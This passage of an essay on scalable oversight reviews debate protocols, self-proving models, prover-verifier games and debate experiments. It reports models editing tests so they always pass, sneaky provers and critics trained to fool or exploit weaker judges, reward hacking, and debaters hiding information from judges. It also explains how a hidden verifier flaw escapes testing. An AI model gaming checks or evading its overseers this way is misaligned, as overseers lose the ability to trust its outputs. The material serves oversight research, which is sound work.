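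During training, an agent that never tries an honest answer cannot learn that honesty has a higher payoff. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, developers can tell from the prover's average payoff whether training has succeeded. But a high payoff is evidence of honesty only if the estimator plays close to its best, since a prover can also get a high payoff by lying to a weak estimator. They therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover.

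The difficulty for the third claim is that the 2018 proposal uses debates for training and then lets the system answer without an opponent. The theorem for prover-estimator debate covers only questions drawn from the training distribution. An agent could play the training game perfectly and still behave differently once it no longer expected a challenge.

The theorem's parameters determine how many errors the work must tolerate. At equilibrium, a prover in prover-estimator debate answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. If ε is 0.1%, up to 50 answers in 10,000 may be wrong. This may be acceptable if the errors are small and scattered, but not if the agent can concentrate them in the few experiments that decide whether its successor is safe. The protocol of Li and colleagues gives a guarantee for each question, but in the example above it would require about 4,700 debates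 on every question that matters.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the 2025 sketch still has many gaps. They mention systematic human error and the possibility that debaters might hide information in their subclaims. A judge who decides only whether a subclaim is true would not notice the hidden information.

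## What trained provers and verifiers have shown

Only experiments can show how trained models behave, because debate theorems leave that open. How much an experiment can show depends on the verifier. If the verifier is a fixed algorithm that has been proved sound, the guarantee covers every prover, and training affects only how often a model proves true claims. If the verifier is itself a trained model, nobody has such a proof, and researchers can only measure how often it accepts false claims from the provers they trained.

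### Models that prove their answers to a fixed verifier

A student who knows that a model gets 90% of algebra questions right still cannot tell whether a particular answer is correct. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training self-proving models, which give an answer and then prove it to a hand-written verifier. The verifier must be sound against every prover, so the student can check each answer separately.

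Their test case is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 212 and 159 it is 53. To prove this, the model sends two further numbers, 1 and −1, and the verifier checks that:

- 53 divides both 212 and 159,
- 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

The verifier accepts a positive number only if it divides both 212 and 159 and is a sum of multiples of them. The first condition means the number is at most 53. The second means it is a multiple of 53, and so at least 53. Only 53 can pass, so the soundness error is zero. The verifier needs no randomness because the claim has a short written proof.

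Amit and colleagues trained a small language model with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. They compared several training methods, in which the model can imitate examples of accepted proofs or write its own and learn from those the verifier accepts. The examples can also include intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the divisor and the two further numbers.

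| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then the verifier's decisions | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The verifier accepted no wrong answers, but it rejected many correct ones. In the second row, it rejected 39.7% of the answers, and about 97% of the rejected answers were correct. In those cases, the model had found the divisor but got the other two numbers wrong. A user who sees a rejection should ask for another attempt before concluding that the answer is wrong.

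Learning from the verifier's decisions took more than a month on a single graphics processor, whereas a run with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes. The first method also works only if the model already produces some acceptable proofs, since it learns nothing from rejected ones.

The percentages in the last column hold for pairs drawn the same way as the training pairs. With other numbers the model might fail more often, but the verifier would still never accept a wrong answer.

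Each task needs its own verifier and a proof that the verifier is sound, and Amit and colleagues also have to train a separate model for each task. *How to Avoid Debate* points out that the approach applies to computations that already have interactive proofs. A fixed verifier without a soundness proof gives much less assurance. For example, developers often reward coding models for passing tests, and Li and colleagues note that in slightly misconfigured training environments, models often edit the tests so that they always pass.

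### Prover-verifier games

For many tasks nobody knows how to write a sound verifier, so researchers have tried to train one. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks against each other. The verifier earns a reward for deciding correctly whether a claim is true. The more powerful prover earns a reward whenever the verifier accepts the claim, even if it is false. Because the verifier can use the prover's messages only as far as it can check them, the researchers hoped the two networks would settle on a sound proof system.

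Whether they do depends on who commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues analysed the equilibria of the game, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy, for each order of play:

| Who commits first | Result at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Prover | The prover's messages carry no information |
| Both at once | The protocol may be sound, but the verifier may also ignore the prover |
| Verifier | The protocol is complete and sound |

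If the prover commits first, the verifier can study its messages and adapt. Any difference between the messages for true and false claims would help the verifier reject the false ones, so the prover does best by revealing nothing. If both commit at once, they can get stuck with a prover that sends no proofs and a verifier that ignores its messages, because neither gains by changing alone.

If the verifier commits first, the prover can search for a false proof that this verifier would accept, so the verifier has to choose a rule that no false proof can satisfy. The definition of soundness uses the same order, fixing the verifier's procedure and then considering every prover.

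In all these cases, the verifier must commit to a strategy before it sees the particular claim. Otherwise it could simply choose to always give the right answer to that claim, and would learn nothing about checking proofs.

The favourable result assumes that the verifier network can represent a sound rule and that training reaches the equilibrium. Computing an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues trained for the version in which both commit at once. High accuracy during training would not have been enough to show that the verifier was sound, because it might have learned to recognize patterns specific to one prover. They therefore froze the verifier and attacked it by training the prover further and by running an optimization program that searched directly for convincing messages.

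In one task, the verifier had to identify the colour of a plus sign in a 10 × 10 image. It could see only part of the image, and the prover advised it where to look. On a scale from 0 to 1 for avoiding false acceptances, the verifier scored 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the optimized messages. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover scored 0 against both. Anil and colleagues add that the verifier may still accept some false proofs that are difficult to find.

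### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to large language models at OpenAI. The task was school mathematics with known answers. One model from the GPT-4 family played two provers, a helpful one and a sneaky one, and a much smaller model played the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct from incorrect solutions by earlier provers.
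2. The prover learned to write solutions that convinced this verifier. It earned rewards for correct ones in its helpful role and for incorrect ones in its sneaky role.

Their main aim was legibility, meaning solutions that people can easily check. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became so strange that people given 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately. After several rounds of the game, the helpful prover solved many more problems than the original model, and people could check its solutions about as well. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports avoiding this loss by having one model solve the problem and another translate the solution into a checkable form.

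People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over successive rounds, although this result comes from a pilot study with some design flaws. If the result holds up, a model that learns to fool a small verifier also gets better at fooling people.

Kirchner and colleagues define soundness as rejecting every incorrect solution from any prover in the same model family as the helpful one. They could not test every such prover, and they write that there is "no simple way" to evaluate whether a verifier is robust to all sneaky provers. They settled for a low rate of false acceptances under a limited set of attacks, in which they trained new sneaky provers against frozen verifiers using three reward schemes. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's training compute resisted all three after the initial round, at least for the 8,000 training steps that the attacks lasted. Verifiers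 with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the schemes until round four.

A larger verifier was not always better, since one as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it.

### Neural interactive proofs

In these games the prover sends only a single message. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, let the verifier ask questions as well, and compared several protocols:

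| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Claims that ideal players could prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Anil and colleagues | 1 | One message | NP |
| Debate | 2, opposed | Several rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | 1 | Several rounds | PSPACE |
| Multi-prover version | 2, isolated from each other | Several rounds | NEXP |

Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the networks in a neural interactive proof form a valid proof system exactly when they are close to an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first. The result requires rewards that depend on the worst possible input. Training usually reduces the average error on a finite set of examples, and a low average error implies a low worst-case error only under further conditions that do not always hold. The last column of the table therefore does not describe what trained networks can do.

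In one experiment, small networks had to decide whether two graphs with about ten vertices each were isomorphic. The verifier became almost perfect when it could question a single prover, while the other protocols brought no improvement. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task, which has a simple question-and-answer solution. The verifier names a random vertex in one graph, and the prover has to name a similar one in the other.

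In a harder task, the verifier had to decide whether a Python program met its written specification. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The provers were GPT-4o and the verifier was the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Every protocol was modestly more accurate than a verifier trained alone, and the two kinds of neural interactive proof improved accuracy the most, by around 11%.

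To get closer to the worst case, Hammond and Adam-Day repeated each test ten times and counted the programs that the verifier misjudged every time. The version with two isolated provers did best. They then replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the right answer during training. After this change, the verifier that trained alone became much more accurate, and debate did particularly well on the programs that verifiers had always misjudged. The ranking therefore depended on training details as well as on which claims a protocol can prove in theory.

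Ten repetitions with the same trained provers also cannot show what other provers would achieve. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating their methods, in their current form, as a guarantee of safety. They add that training provers to mislead a verifier could produce models that manipulate people.

### Debate experiments

Most debate experiments measure whether a person or a weaker model judges answers more accurately after reading a debate. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which an adviser argues for one answer without an opponent.

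*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarizes the mixed results from 2024. Khan and others found that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. Kenton and others found weak effects or none when the judge saw all the information. Some of the benefit may have come from finding evidence for the judge rather than from exposing bad reasoning. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which consultancy did harm, because judges agreed more often with more capable consultants and became less accurate as a result.

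In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates, but fell slightly after consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people who started with mainstream beliefs, accuracy fell further after consultancy, from 63.4% to 55.9%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also found that debate helped people and consultancy did not. The results were mixed when language models were the judges. In one version of the experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

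Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that predicts when debate will help a weaker model judge a stronger one. A proposer wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The table shows how much debate changed the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

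| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row was only 7.3 points. The changes in the second and third rows are not statistically significant. In those two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at this task and the judge checks the critic's objections. They treat this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

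Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. The debate theorems rely on many rounds, so these experiments hardly test them.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash for many steps on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. When the model trained without an opponent, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its rewards kept rising, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

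They then added a critic, which received whatever share of the reward the solver did not. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level through many more steps. Neither method used known correct answers. Training on those answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without the critic and training on known answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain, because developers without known answers could not tell when accuracy had peaked and they should stop training.

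The result depended on limiting each critique to at most 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players. They discuss a similar experiment by Wells and others, in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The word limit kept the first critic from exploiting the frozen judge's preference for length, but the judge still had the same weaknesses, and a differently trained critic might exploit another one.

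### What a clean test record can establish

Suppose a trained verifier rejects all 3,000 false claims it is given. If the trials are independent and each false claim has the same probability p of being accepted, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. For p = 0.1% this is about 5%, so we can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 0.1%. In general, n trials without a failure give a 95% upper limit on p of about 3/n.

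Matching the error bound of 20 rounds of the graph protocol, about one in a million, would take some three million trials without an error. Matching 2⁻¹²⁸ would take about 10³⁹. The judges in the debate experiments were far from error-free, and GPT-5.2 still misjudged almost 10% of its cases after the debates.

A bigger problem is that the limit applies only to provers and claims drawn in the same way as those in the test. Suppose the verifier accepts any wrong solution that contains a certain odd phrase, and the tested provers use this phrase once in 100,000 attempts. The test will miss the flaw about 97% of the time. A prover that later discovers the phrase can get every wrong solution accepted by including it. The limit of 0.1% was correct for the tested provers but does not apply to this new one. The verifier for greatest common divisors cannot fail this way, because no numbers exist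 that would prove a wrong answer.

If one prover made all the attempts in the 3,000 trials, they also amount to only a single observation of what training produces. Suppose a laboratory trains ten provers separately and none of them learns to fool the verifier. The laboratory can then conclude with 95% confidence only that at most about 26% of provers trained this way would learn to fool the verifier. To lower that limit to 0.1%, it would have to train about 3,000 provers.

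Even for the tested provers, a failure rate of 0.1% may be too high. A prover with its own copy of the verifier could test its attempts in private, as a cheating prover can after the Fiat-Shamir transformation, and would need about 1,000 attempts on average to find one that passes.

The sample did not include stronger provers, and there is some evidence that strength matters. A 2025 study by Engels and others, cited by Elasky and colleagues, compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

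### How far adversarial training helps

Supporters of trained verifiers can reply that nobody has to rely on a random sample of provers. In adversarial training, developers train provers to fool the verifier, then train the verifier to reject the false proofs those provers find. In red-teaming, people or models look for failures by any means available. These methods would probably find the example's odd phrase. It would come up about eight times in a training run of 8,000 steps with 100 attempts each, and a prover rewarded for each success would soon use it more often.

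The experiments partly support this reply. Anil and colleagues' verifier withstood nearly all messages optimized to fool it. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, successful attacks generally took more training steps in later rounds. Making attacks require more training is useful if real provers have fewer resources than the red team. Testers can also inspect the verifier's weights and calculate how each change to a message affects its decision, which a deployed prover cannot do. Kirchner and colleagues say that a more complete evaluation would include attacks that use the weights in this way.

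However, as with audits of cryptographic software, a search that finds nothing does not give a probability that no flaw is left. Hardness assumptions also rest on failed attacks, but those attacks are stronger evidence because the hash functions in use are short public programs and many people have attacked the same ones for years. A trained verifier can have billions of parameters, and each round of training replaces it with a different one, for which the earlier failed attacks are weaker evidence. Cryptographers can also choose longer keys to leave a margin for better attacks, whereas nobody knows how to make a trained verifier harder to fool by a calculable factor. Even with these advantages, a cryptographic scheme can fail, as HAWK did.

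Adversarial training helps least with overseeing models more capable than any that exist today, the problem that most concerns AI safety researchers, because a red team cannot include provers that nobody can yet build. Developers can imitate the gap in ability by making the judge weaker. Kenton and colleagues did this and found that the model learned to exploit a weaker judge sooner, and that an extra round of debate made up for this. Applying such results to future systems requires assuming that a weak judge fails against today's models in much the same way as a better judge will fail against stronger ones, and more trials with today's models cannot test that assumption.
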